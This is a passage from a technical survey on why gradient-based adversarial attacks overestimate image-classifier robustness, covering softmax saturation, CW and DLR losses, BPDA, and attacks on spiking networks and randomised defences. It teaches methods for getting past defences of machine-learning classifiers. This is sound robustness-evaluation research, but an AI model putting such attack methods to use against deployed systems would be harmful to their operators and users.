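Software normally computes the two halves separately, with $p_r$ as the coefficient of $\nabla_x z_r$ and $p_y - 1$ as the coefficient of $\nabla_x z_y$. At a gap of 20, $e^{-20}$ is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, so the computer gets $p_y$ by dividing 1 by $1 + 2 \times 10^{-9}$. But single-precision numbers just above 1 are about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ apart, so the sum rounds to 1, $p_y$ is exactly 1, and $p_y - 1$ is zero. This happens at any gap above about 16.6.

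The rival's coefficient is still $2 \times 10^{-9}$, because single precision can store very small numbers accurately when they don't have to be added to 1. So the attack continues without the true label's term in its gradient, raising the rival's logit without accounting for changes in the true label's. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the rival's logit at a rate of 1 and the true label's at a rate of 3. The attack should darken the pixel, but it brightens it because the computed gradient is positive.

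When the gap exceeds about 104, $e^{-\Delta}$ is less than half the smallest positive number that single precision can store, so the rival's coefficient also underflows to zero and PGD stops moving. On hardware that replaces the very smallest numbers with zero to save time, this happens at a gap of about 87. It can also happen at smaller gaps because the chain rule multiplies the coefficient by derivatives inside the network, which may be small too.

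Both thresholds depend on the number format in which the computer evaluates the softmax:

| Number format | True label's term rounds to zero above a gap of | Rival's term underflows above a gap of |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (half precision) | 7.6 | 17.3 |
| 32-bit (single precision) | 16.6 | 104 |
| 64-bit (double precision) | 36.7 | 745 |

Running the attack in double precision therefore helps with moderate saturation, but a classifier with large enough logits will defeat that too.

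### Rescaling the logits

Multiplying every logit by the same positive constant leaves their order unchanged, so the classifier makes the same decision on every image and its true robust accuracy stays the same. But the multiplication can make the gradient zero. For example, logits of 4 and 2 give the true label a probability of 0.88. Multiplying them by 100 gives 400 and 200, and the cross-entropy gradient is then zero in single precision. A network's logits can be scaled this way by multiplying the weights and biases of its last layer. Ordinary training also tends to make logits larger, because once a network labels its training images correctly, larger logits lower the loss further.

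The attacker can undo the change by dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss. Croce and Hein tested this on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues trained in 2019. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and each time ran 100 iterations of PGD on 1,000 images with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was largely ineffective. Dividing the logits by a larger constant restored the gradient and brought the measured robust accuracy much closer to the true value.

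In their larger evaluation, the network's accuracy was 81.30% on clean images and 79.67% under AutoPGD with the cross-entropy loss. It was 47.99% under Square Attack, which uses no gradient, and 40.22% under AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Atzmon and colleagues had themselves reported 43.17%, so they probably hadn't relied on cross-entropy PGD. Someone who did would have estimated the network's robust accuracy at almost twice the AutoAttack figure.

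Such a complete failure seems unusual. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD with several losses on 15 CIFAR-10 networks under $\ell_\infty$ budgets. On the Atzmon network, replacing cross-entropy with a loss that works directly on the logits lowered accuracy from 79.12% to 40.07%. Among the other 14 networks, the same replacement lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 2.7 points on 11 and raised it by up to one point on three.

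### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, which Papernot and co-authors proposed in 2016, is the best-known defence whose apparent robustness came from saturation. It trains a first network with a softmax that divides the logits by a constant $T$, called the temperature. It then trains a second network, at the same temperature, to reproduce the first network's probabilities. The second network is used with $T$ reset to 1.

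Training on these softer probabilities was meant to make the second network less sensitive to small changes in its input. But that network has learned to produce logits that give confident predictions after division by $T$. Without the division, the gaps between its logits are $T$ times larger than the ones the softmax received in training. At a temperature of 100, a gap that was 5 after division becomes 500, far above the 104 at which the gradient becomes zero in single precision.

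Attacks that computed gradients through the softmax mostly failed, so defensive distillation looked very strong. In *Defensive Distillation Is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner changed the attack so that the saturated softmax no longer shrank the gradient to zero, and the defence stopped protecting the model.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, repeated the comparison on 100 test images. The distilled network kept 95% robust accuracy under the original style of attack and 99% under AutoPGD with cross-entropy. AutoPGD's automatic step sizes could not help, because a step along a zero gradient does not change the input, whatever the step size. When the attack used the logits instead of the softmax, accuracy fell to 1%.

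### The logit-margin loss

The simplest remedy is to leave out the softmax. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss is the margin with its sign reversed:

$$\mathrm{CW}(x, y) = -z_y + \max_{i \neq y} z_i$$

The loss $z_r - z_y$, where $y$ is the true class and $r$ is the highest-scoring wrong class, is positive exactly when the classifier makes an error. Its gradient, $\nabla_x z_r - \nabla_x z_y$, has no probability factor to shrink it to zero. SecML-Torch's *Defeating Zero Gradients*, a tutorial for a software library of attacks, changes only the loss in PGD to this one and gets a robust accuracy of 0.00.

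As the logits grow, the most likely wrong class receives almost all the probability not assigned to the true label. In exact arithmetic, the direction of the cross-entropy gradient therefore approaches that of the CW gradient. When the cross-entropy loss saturates and its gradient is rounded to zero, the CW loss still gives the attacker approximately the same direction that rounding removed.

Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the CW loss. Multiplying every logit by a positive constant multiplies the loss and its gradient by that constant, so the gradient's sign stays the same. Croce and Hein point out that extreme rescaling could still mask the gradient in principle, but the constant would have to be so large or small that it fell outside the range of the number format.

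A more practical weakness of the CW loss is that it includes only one rival class at a time. If the nearest rival at the start is hard to reach and another class is easy, the attack may use up its iterations on the harder one. Cross-entropy gives every class some weight, which may be why it did slightly better than CW on three of Yu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks and on all five of their MNIST networks.

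The CW loss cannot help if the saturation occurs inside the network. *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Jain, 2024) studied networks that apply a softmax in every attention block, which sets how much each part of the image influences the others. These inner softmax functions can underflow too, and this weakened both CW attacks and ordinary PGD. Jain's remedy is to search for good scaling factors for the inputs to these functions. Unlike rescaling the final logits, this can change the network's predictions, so the attacker has to check the resulting images on the original network.

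### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

Croce and Hein designed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss to be unaffected by scale:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = \frac{z_r - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

As before, $r$ is the highest-scoring wrong class, while $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest of all the logits. Multiplying all logits by a positive constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, and adding a constant cancels out in both, so neither changes the loss. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 with the first class correct give a loss of $-2/4 = -0.5$, and so do 500, 300 and 100. The loss lies between $-1$ and 0 when the prediction is correct and is positive when it is wrong.

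The denominator favours images on which the top two logits are close together and the third is well below them. It also lets the attack raise the loss without getting closer to an error. If the third logit in the example drops from 1 to $-5$, the loss rises from $-0.5$ to $-0.2$, although the true label's logit is still 2 above the next highest.

A targeted version fixes the wrong class $t$ in advance:

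$$\frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})}$$

Croce and Hein ran the targeted attack against each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores and counted an input as successfully attacked if any of these runs succeeded. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, this gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted attack in 35 of 36 cases. Part of the advantage may come from extra computation, since the untargeted attack had only five restarts.

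The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for five of the CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested. Each network is named by its training method. All the attacks except AutoAttack are versions of AutoPGD, and the last column gives the robust accuracy each network's creators had published.

| Training method | Cross-entropy | DLR | Targeted DLR | AutoAttack | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
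| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.75 | 46.03 | 44.28 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Level-set training (the Atzmon network) | 79.67 | 44.50 | 41.16 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.40 | 49.40 | 37.54 | 36.45 | 68.7 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 69.62 | 36.58 | 29.73 | 26.93 | 66.9 |
| A replacement for the cross-entropy loss | 89.48 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 31.4 |

On the adversarially trained network, all the losses give similar results, and plain DLR is slightly worse than cross-entropy. On the other networks, cross-entropy overestimates robustness by 35 to 89 points. Across Croce and Hein's main set of networks, the robustness measured with targeted DLR was never more than 12 points above that measured with the best single attack.

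DLR needs at least three classes, and its targeted version needs four. If the leading logits are nearly equal, its denominator approaches zero, and Pintor and colleagues found that this severely weakened the attack on one detector of adversarial examples. DLR also fails when the gradients of the logits are useless, as they are for a classifier whose output changes abruptly from point to point. Cross-entropy remains useful because it keeps lowering the true label's probability after the first error, and it beat DLR in all nine of Croce and Hein's tests on randomized defences.

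### Choosing a scale for the cross-entropy loss

Another remedy keeps the softmax but adjusts its input logits. Yu and colleagues build on an earlier loss, MIFPE, which divides the logits by the current gap between the top two. The gap entering the softmax is then always 1, however large the original logits were. The attack treats the divisor as a constant when it computes the gradient.

Yu and colleagues asked whether 1 is the best gap, and looked for the gap $t$ that maximises the gradient's coefficient. With two classes and a correct label, this means maximising $t/(1 + e^t)$, which gives $t = 1 + e^{-t}$, or $t \approx 1.28$. With more classes, the best value depends on all the logits, so their version, T-MIFPE, recomputes it at every iteration.

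The two versions differed by at most about 0.2 points on the 15 CIFAR-10 networks. On 14 of them, accuracy under T-MIFPE with 100 iterations was within 0.4 points of accuracy under AutoAttack, which used at least 4,900 iterations. On the other network, T-MIFPE left accuracy at 47.05%, while AutoAttack lowered it to 39.76%.

Yu and colleagues conclude that floating-point error is the basic reason cross-entropy PGD overestimates robustness. That is clearly right for the Atzmon network, but less certain for the others. They assume a fixed maximum rounding error, $2^{-23}$ in single precision. This fits the true label's term, where the computer subtracts numbers close to 1, but elsewhere rounding error shrinks with the number until underflow. Rescaling also changes the weight of each wrong class, which could make the attack stronger even without rounding error. Repeating the cross-entropy attack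 in double precision would help separate the two explanations.

The weighting matters even when no number comes close to underflow, for example in a classifier with very small logits. Suppose a ten-class network gives the true label a logit of 0.5, its nearest rival 0.4, and the other eight classes 0. The cross-entropy gradient gives the rival only 16% of the weight on wrong classes, so the attack mostly pushes towards eight classes that are further away. Multiplying the logits by 20 raises the rival's share to 99.7%.

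*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) may describe a real case of this. The defence it examines, GAIRAT, gives some training images more weight than others. Multiplying the logits by a positive constant during PGD reduced the network's measured accuracy from 55% to 44%. An evaluator who only tried dividing the logits would have missed this drop, so it makes sense to try both.

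An attack can also remove the effect of scale by using only angles. In *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compute the attack from the angle between the features in the network's second-to-last layer and the weights of each class. Multiplying the weights by a positive constant does not change that angle.

### Imbalanced gradients

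The CW gradient is the difference between two terms, $\nabla_x z_r$ and $\nabla_x z_y$. If one is much larger, it determines almost every sign in the update, a problem known as imbalanced gradients. The attack then fails if following the larger term leads only to a small gain while following the smaller one would lead to an error.

This can happen with a single pixel. Let $x$ be the change in its value, between $-1$ and 1, and suppose that

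$$z_r = -3x, \qquad z_y = 2 - 30\,\mathrm{clip}(x, -0.01, 0.03)$$

where clip holds $x$ within the stated range. The true label's logit changes steeply in a narrow strip around the original image and is flat everywhere else. At $x = 0$, the CW loss has a slope of $-3 + 30 = 27$, so the attack moves right. At $x = 0.03$ the true label's logit stops falling, and any further movement lowers the loss. With small steps, PGD stays near that point, where the true label still leads by 1.19.

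The model makes an error in the other direction, at $x = -1$, where the rival's logit is 3 and the true label's is only 2.3. An attack that only raised $z_r$ would have moved left from the start and found this error. Evaluators can therefore attack one term alone for the first iterations and then switch to the full loss. They should try each term in turn, since they don't know beforehand which one is misleading.

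The remedies for saturation don't help here. Rescaling the logits multiplies both terms by the same amount, and double precision makes no difference because the gradient is already large and accurately calculated.

A very large step can get past the narrow strip. With a step of 2, twice the budget, PGD moves from 0 to the right-hand edge at $x = 1$, where the slope is $-3$, and then jumps to the error at $x = -1$. Croce and Hein saw a similar effect on two networks trained by bilateral adversarial training. Under PGD with the CW loss, the networks' accuracy was 61.7% and 70.1% with a step of a tenth of the budget, and 55.7% and 61.6% with a step of twice the budget.

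On most other networks, steps that large made the attack significantly worse. Croce and Hein suggest that these defences change the loss in a way that favours rough random search over careful gradient steps. Imbalanced gradients would produce that pattern, but so would other kinds of irregular loss. AutoAttack brought both networks below 30% accuracy, so most of the overestimate remained even with the large steps.

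## Model components with no usable derivative

Backpropagation computes a gradient by multiplying the derivatives of the operations between the image and the loss. If one operation has a derivative of zero, every path through it contributes nothing to the gradient, however large the other derivatives are. The output of rounding stays constant over a range of inputs and then jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. A threshold, like the one in PatchZero, behaves the same way, as does JPEG compression, which rounds the strength of the light and dark patterns in each small block of an image.

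Other operations have jumps but are not flat between them. The gradient between two jumps is non-zero and correct, but it leaves out the jumps, which may account for most of the change in the loss. Athalye and colleagues call all these cases, along with numerical instability, shattered gradients.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes an undefended network with an extra layer that rounds the logits extremely finely. The rounding makes every gradient zero but barely changes the classifier's decisions. An attacker can delete the layer, or estimate the slope by comparing the outputs for nearby images. One published defence was similar. It passed its outputs through $\log(\exp(y))$, which returns $y$ in exact arithmetic but makes the gradient numerically unstable. Removing that step was enough to break the defence.

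### Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation

An attacker can't simply delete most components, because the later layers depend on their output. Athalye and colleagues therefore keep the component when they compute the model's output and replace only its derivative. They call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker first chooses a differentiable function whose output is close to the component's. Each iteration then has four steps:

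1. Run the image through the real model, including the exact component, and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate from the loss to the component's output as usual.
3. Multiply by the derivative of the smooth substitute instead of the component's own derivative.
4. Backpropagate the rest of the way to the image, take a PGD step and project.

When the component's output is close to its input, the identity function can serve as the substitute. Its derivative is 1, so the gradient passes through the component unchanged. Researchers had already used this method, called the straight-through estimator, to train networks with discrete parts.

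Suppose a model takes a single number $x$, rounds it down to one decimal to get $r(x)$, and assigns class A if $r(x)$ is at least 0.45 and class B otherwise. The input is 0.52, the true class is A, and the budget is 0.05. The margin is $r(x) - 0.45$, and the chain rule gives its derivative as

$$1 \times r'(x) = 1 \times 0 = 0$$

PGD therefore never changes $x$. BPDA replaces $r'(x)$ with 1, so the attack lowers $x$. With steps of 0.01, $x$ goes to 0.51, then 0.50, then 0.49. The first two steps leave the margin at 0.05, because both values round down to 0.5. But 0.49 rounds down to 0.4, so the margin becomes $-0.05$ and the predicted class changes.

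The attacker needs the exact forward pass to see what the real model does. Suppose the class flipped above 0.55 instead, and the budget were 0.1. An attack on a copy of the model without rounding would find an error at 0.56 and might stop there, but the real model rounds 0.56 down to 0.5 and still gives the right class. BPDA would continue to 0.60, where the real model makes an error.

If the substitute also replaces the component on the forward pass of a deep network, the later layers receive values that never occur in the real model, and their gradients at those values may be quite different. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute on both passes, rather than only the backward pass, made the attack many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another.

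The BPDA gradient is approximate, so the attack often needs more iterations than ordinary PGD. It can also fail because the attacker chose a poor substitute, which seems to have happened in one of the attacks on local gradient smoothing described above.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues developed BPDA for a study of defences at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. They selected all nine accepted papers that claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a mathematical proof, which excluded two defences with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. One of the nine proposed its method as a way to detect adversarial examples, not as a defence.

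The attacker in the study knew everything about the classifier and the defence except the random numbers drawn at test time. Each attack used the dataset and kept to the perturbation budget in the paper that proposed the defence, so a success contradicted that paper's claim. On ImageNet, Athalye and colleagues tried to cause a specific wrong label, chosen at random, which is harder than causing any wrong label.

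| Defence | How it obscures the gradient | Data | Budget | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Thresholds | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 0% |
| Input transformations | Rounding, compression, randomness | ImageNet | 0.005 ($\ell_2$) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detector with no useful gradient | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomness | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 0% |
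| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | ImageNet | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Long computation | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Long computation | MNIST | 0.005 ($\ell_2$) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Does not | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Does not | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 ($\ell_\infty$) | 15% |

The study classes six of the seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients as completely broken and the seventh, Defense-GAN, as partly broken. These results are for each defence alone, although several papers also proposed combining theirs with adversarial training. The attacks did not refute the claims of the two defences without obfuscated gradients. However, the claim for cascade adversarial training was only 16% accuracy, while ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70% at the same small perturbation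 budget.

Athalye and colleagues examined every paper that met their criteria, so they didn't pick out easy targets, but the sample is still only nine papers from one conference. Only four of the nine had complete public code, so they built their own versions of the others, which may differ from the originals. For thermometer encoding and the input transformations, they reproduced the published robustness before breaking the defenses.

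### Thermometer encoding

Buckman and colleagues proposed thermometer encoding to make networks respond less linearly to their inputs, because Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to linearity. The encoding replaces each pixel value $x$ between 0 and 1 with $l$ binary entries. Entry $k$ is 1 if $x > k/l$ and 0 otherwise. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in $x$ either leaves the encoding the same or flips an entry, so the encoding's derivative with respect to $x$ is zero wherever it exists.

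Buckman and colleagues designed an attack for the encoded values. Under this attack, a network with thermometer encoding alone was 50% accurate, and a network that also trained on examples from the attack was 80% accurate.

For BPDA, Athalye and colleagues used the substitute

$$\hat\tau_k(x) = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\ 0),\ 1\big)$$

Rounding this up gives the exact encoding. (The paper describes it as rounding down, apparently by mistake, since that would give 0 at every level for any $x$ below 1.) The substitute's derivative is 1 for levels below $x$ and 0 for levels above it. For $x = 0.66$, the attack adds up the gradients at the six entries that are already 1 and ignores the seventh, which would be the next to become 1 as $x$ increases. This crude approximation still lowered accuracy to 0% without adversarial training, and to 1% at half the budget.

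The accuracy of the adversarially trained network with the encoding fell from 80% to 30% under a stronger attack. That is 17 points below the 47% for adversarial training without the encoding, so the encoding seems to have made the network less robust. Adversarial training only helps against errors that its attack can find, and this network was trained on examples from a weak attack.

Buckman and colleagues' own results already showed that 80% was too high, because adversarial examples computed on an ordinary adversarially trained network had lowered their network's accuracy to 67%.

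### Compressing or rebuilding the image

Guo and colleagues proposed transforming the image before classifying it, in the hope that this would destroy the perturbation. They tested five transformations:

- cropping and rescaling;
- reducing the number of colour levels;
- JPEG compression;
- dropping random pixels and filling them in smoothly (total variance minimisation);
- rebuilding the image from small patches of clean images (image quilting).

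The strongest defense in Guo and colleagues' original paper kept more than 60% accuracy on ImageNet under the attacks tested there. They attributed this partly to the attacker not knowing which random choices the defense makes at test time.

All five transformations return an image that looks much like the original, so the identity function is a natural substitute for them when computing gradients. Athalye and colleagues used it to attack colour reduction and JPEG compression. Cropping is differentiable but random, so they averaged the gradient over many random crops. Total variance minimisation and quilting needed both techniques. The attack produced the chosen wrong label for every image and reduced accuracy to 0%, at the smallest perturbation budget Guo and colleagues had considered.

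BPDA with the identity differs from ignoring the transformation because it computes the gradient at the compressed image in every iteration. If compression has erased part of the perturbation, the loss and gradient reflect that, and the next step can add something that survives. An attack that leaves out compression may put its whole perturbation into fine detail that JPEG discards. Pintor and colleagues give an evaluation by Das and colleagues as an example of this mistake. That evaluation computed the attack on the model without its JPEG step, which amounts to a transfer attack from an undefended network.

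### k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, deliberately break the gradient with an activation function, k-WTA, that keeps the $k$ largest outputs of a layer and sets the others to zero. If a layer with $k = 1$ produces 2.00, 1.99 and 0.50, it passes on 2.00, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image then raises the second output to 2.01, the layer passes on 0, 2.01 and 0 instead, and the next layer receives a very different input. Xiao and colleagues argue that these jumps are dense enough to stop a gradient search but do little harm to training.

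*On Adaptive Attacks* tested k-WTA on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, with each layer keeping a tenth of its outputs. The defence's published accuracy in this setting was 13.1% with standard training and 50.0% with adversarial training. PGD with 400 steps instead of the original 40 didn't reliably raise the loss, and seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. This was because the margin near a clean image changes in jumps. A plot showed it jumping repeatedly between roughly constant levels within a change of 0.1% to the input, so a gradient computed at one level describes only that level.

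The successful attack averaged over a much larger neighbourhood. At each of 100 steps, it drew 20,000 random perturbations, in pairs $\delta$ and $-\delta$, with a standard deviation equal to the budget. This lowered accuracy to 0% for the standard network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The defence again did worse than ordinary adversarial training.

It is not entirely clear what the attack averaged. The formula in the paper averages backpropagated gradients, but the text describes a black-box attack that estimates the slope from finite differences. A finite-difference estimate based on $M$ model evaluations has the form

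$$g(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2 M}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2} \delta_j\,\big[L(x + \delta_j) - L(x - \delta_j)\big]$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the perturbations. This estimate includes the jumps, whereas an average of gradients doesn't. In the rounding example, the backpropagated gradient is zero at 0.48 and at 0.56, and averaging any number of zeros gives zero. But 0.48 rounds down to 0.4 and 0.56 to 0.5, so the losses differ and the estimate points towards the error. On k-WTA networks the gradients on the plateaus aren't zero, so averaging them might also have helped.

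The original evaluation used transfer attacks from an independently trained copy of the network, which Xiao and colleagues considered the strongest kind of black-box attack. *On Adaptive Attacks* disagrees, because even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

### Networks made of thresholds

Binarised networks contain thresholds throughout because they restrict values inside the network to two levels to save memory and computation. According to Serban and colleagues, these networks show stronger gradient masking than full-precision networks, which sometimes makes them look more robust than they are.

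Spiking neural networks, which imitate the pulses of biological neurons to save energy, have the same problem. Each neuron keeps a running total called its membrane potential. At every time step, the total decays a little and the neuron adds its weighted inputs. If the total exceeds a threshold, the neuron outputs 1, called a spike, and usually resets the total to zero. Otherwise it outputs 0. The derivative of this output is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined.

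Gradient training would be impossible with the true derivative, so researchers use the exact threshold on the forward pass and a smooth substitute on the backward pass, just as in BPDA. The literature calls the substitute derivative a surrogate gradient. A common choice is

$$g(u) = \frac{\alpha}{2\big[1 + (\tfrac{\pi}{2}\alpha u)^2\big]}$$

where $u$ is the membrane potential minus the threshold and $\alpha$ controls how sharply the function peaks at $u = 0$.

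When a spiking neural network has been trained with a substitute derivative, backpropagating through it gives a non-zero gradient by default, so an evaluator may not notice that the attack depends on that substitute. Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, describe using the training substitute in the attack as common practice, and warn that it can make attacks ineffective. They run each attack with several substitutes of different shapes and widths, and count it as successful if any of them works.

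The attacker may not know which substitute derivative the model was trained with. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out that this substitute does not affect the network's outputs, so a copy of the model made only for inference need not contain it. The paper's attack instead adjusts its substitute to the membrane potentials.

### Sharp and wide substitutes

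A larger $\alpha$ gives a sharper peak, which resembles the real threshold more closely, but neurons far from the threshold then contribute almost nothing to the gradient. For a neuron at a distance of 0.5 from its threshold, the formula above gives 0.29 when $\alpha = 2$ and 0.04 when $\alpha = 20$. For a neuron exactly at the threshold, it gives 1 and 10. Backpropagation multiplies these factors across layers and time steps, so the gradient along a path through several distant neurons soon vanishes.

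Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, choose the sharpness separately for each neuron, time step and image. They measure how far the gradient has vanished at a distance $|u|$ from the threshold by the share of the substitute's area that lies within that distance:

$$G(|u|) = \int_{-|u|}^{|u|} g(t)\,dt$$

The vanishing $G$ is 0 at the threshold and approaches 1 far from it. The attack keeps a running average of each neuron's distance from the threshold, $|u|$, and sets $\alpha$ to a constant $\omega$ divided by that average. Because $G$ rises more and more slowly with distance, its average over the attack can't exceed its value at the average distance, so $\omega$ sets an upper limit on the average vanishing. In practice the attack also adds a term for how much $|u|$ varies, which makes the substitute slightly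 wider.

For the substitute above, a limit of 0.87 corresponds to $\omega \approx 3.07$. A neuron that stays about 0.5 from its threshold then gets $\alpha \approx 6$, while one that stays within about 0.05 gets $\alpha \approx 61$. Wang and colleagues search for the $\omega$ that gives the strongest attack.

When a sharper substitute for the step function is described as a more accurate gradient, "accurate" can only mean that the substitute is closer to the step function, since that function's true derivative is zero and useless to the attacker. The better test is whether the attack finds more adversarial examples with the sharper substitute.

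The table gives attack success rates in per cent at a budget of 8/255. HART is an earlier attack that uses both the firing rates and the timing of spikes. In every column, the substitute is combined with SA-PGD, a version of PGD that Wang and colleagues designed for inexact gradients. SA-PGD uses momentum and a separate step size for each pixel.

| Network | Training substitute | HART | Adaptive substitute |
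|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 75.11 | 79.49 | 88.44 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES (a variant of adversarial training) | 66.24 | 72.47 | 79.56 |
| CIFAR-10, parallel spiking neurons | 78.62 | 43.43 | 98.56 |
| CIFAR-10, random (Poisson) input spikes | 60.64 | 63.60 | 62.84 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 88.26 | 90.80 | 93.19 |
| CIFAR10-DVS (recordings from an event camera) | 35.40 | 34.80 | 49.10 |

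The largest change is for parallel spiking neurons, which have no fixed threshold or reset. The attack failed 21.4% of the time with the training substitute but only 1.4% with the adaptive one, so almost all the apparent robustness was false. The failure rate roughly halved, from 24.9% to 11.6%, for the adversarially trained network in the first row. The gain was much smaller for random input spikes, where HART was slightly stronger.

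On the network in the first row, tuning a single fixed $\alpha$ for the attack gave about two-thirds of the improvement, raising the success rate from 75.11% to 84.04%. Adapting $\alpha$ to each neuron added another 4.4 points. An evaluator with little time could therefore try several fixed values of $\alpha$ instead.

The networks may be even weaker than the table shows, because it is based on at most 100 iterations and success rates were still rising slightly after 1,000. Many earlier evaluations used far fewer. Wang and colleagues found that two published attacks for spiking networks did worse than the plain training substitute, although the original papers had reported the opposite after 10 iterations. They suggest that those attacks raise the loss quickly at first and then stall. Schmolli and colleagues' use of several substitutes is an improvement, but their main PGD attacks also ran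 for only 10 steps per substitute.

Adversarial training for spiking networks typically uses 5 to 10 PGD steps with the training substitute, an attack that misses many errors. Thermometer encoding had the same problem. A stronger attack during training might produce more robust networks.

### A defence that shrinks the substitute gradient

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MPD-SGR*, make the substitute gradient smaller on purpose. Their substitute is a triangle that is zero whenever the membrane potential is more than $\gamma$ from the threshold. They treat the potentials as normally distributed, with mean $\mu$ relative to the threshold and standard deviation $\sigma$, so the share within the triangle is

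$$\Omega = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu + \gamma}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{\mu - \gamma}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training adds a penalty on $\Omega$. With $\gamma = \sigma = 1$, moving the mean from the threshold to 3 below it lowers the share from 68% to 2%.

This could make a network more robust, because a small change to the image is less likely to push a neuron across a distant threshold. But it also removes the gradient that an attack using the same triangle relies on, because a neuron outside the triangle contributes nothing to that gradient, even if an allowed perturbation could make the neuron fire.

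On CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, the network kept 20.55% accuracy under seven-step PGD, compared with 8.55% for the best of five other defences. With adversarial training, the figures were 33.38% and 29.52%, respectively.

Jiang and colleagues deny that their method works by obfuscating gradients. They found that the defence improved accuracy against white-box attacks, transfer attacks and random noise, and that transfer attacks were weaker than white-box attacks. This is some evidence of real robustness, but it doesn't exclude partial masking, because transfer attacks are often weak and random noise is rarely the worst perturbation. The training substitute also looked fairly effective against parallel spiking neurons, with an attack success rate of almost 79%, until a better substitute raised the rate to almost 99%.

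Wang and colleagues did not test MPD-SGR. Their attack would test it well because it widens the substitute for the same neurons that the penalty moves away from the threshold. If accuracy stayed near 20% under that attack, most of the gain would probably be real.

### Semi-discrete classifiers

A single discrete choice in an otherwise smooth network can cause similar problems. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Kai Wang, 2026) adds a second classifier to adversarially trained networks. The original classifier first labels a batch of images. The second uses those labels to compute a centre for each class, mixes these centres with averages from the whole dataset, and assigns each image to the nearest centre.

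Picking the highest-scoring label is a discrete step, so training uses the straight-through estimator. A small perturbation can change a label, which moves the class centres abruptly. The paper acknowledges that standard gradient attacks fail here, so a naive evaluation would make the defence look more robust than it is. It proposes computing attacks on several differentiable stand-ins, including the original classifier, and keeping the result that is worst for the defence.

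This is a sensible precaution, but its value depends on how good the stand-ins are. An attack on the original classifier alone, for example, leaves out the moving centres. An evaluation of this design also needs a threat model that covers the rest of the batch, because the centres depend on every image in it and an attacker can change the label of one image by altering another.

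## Randomised defences and long chains of computation

Some defences contain only differentiable operations and still defeat ordinary PGD. Many of them use fresh randomness on each run, so the gradient changes between runs. Others place a long chain of operations between the image and the label, and the gradient shrinks or grows out of control during backpropagation. Diffusion-based purifiers combine both problems, and evaluators took several years to attack them properly.

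### Averaging the gradient over random draws

Suppose a defence applies a random transformation $t$ to the image, such as a shift by a few pixels, and then classifies the result with $f$. The attacker knows the distribution of $t$ but not which value the defence will draw. An attack that backpropagates through a single draw finds a change to the image that fools $f$ under that draw but may fail under the next.

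The attacker should therefore raise the average loss over all draws:

$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(f(t(x)), y)\big]$$

The distribution of $t$ doesn't depend on $x$, so if the loss has no jumps, the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients. The attacker can estimate it from $k$ draws:

$$\nabla_x J(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)), y)$$

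Athalye and colleagues attack randomised defences with Expectation over Transformation (EOT). At every PGD iteration, the attack samples the defence's randomness $k$ times, backpropagates through each sample, averages the gradients and takes one step.

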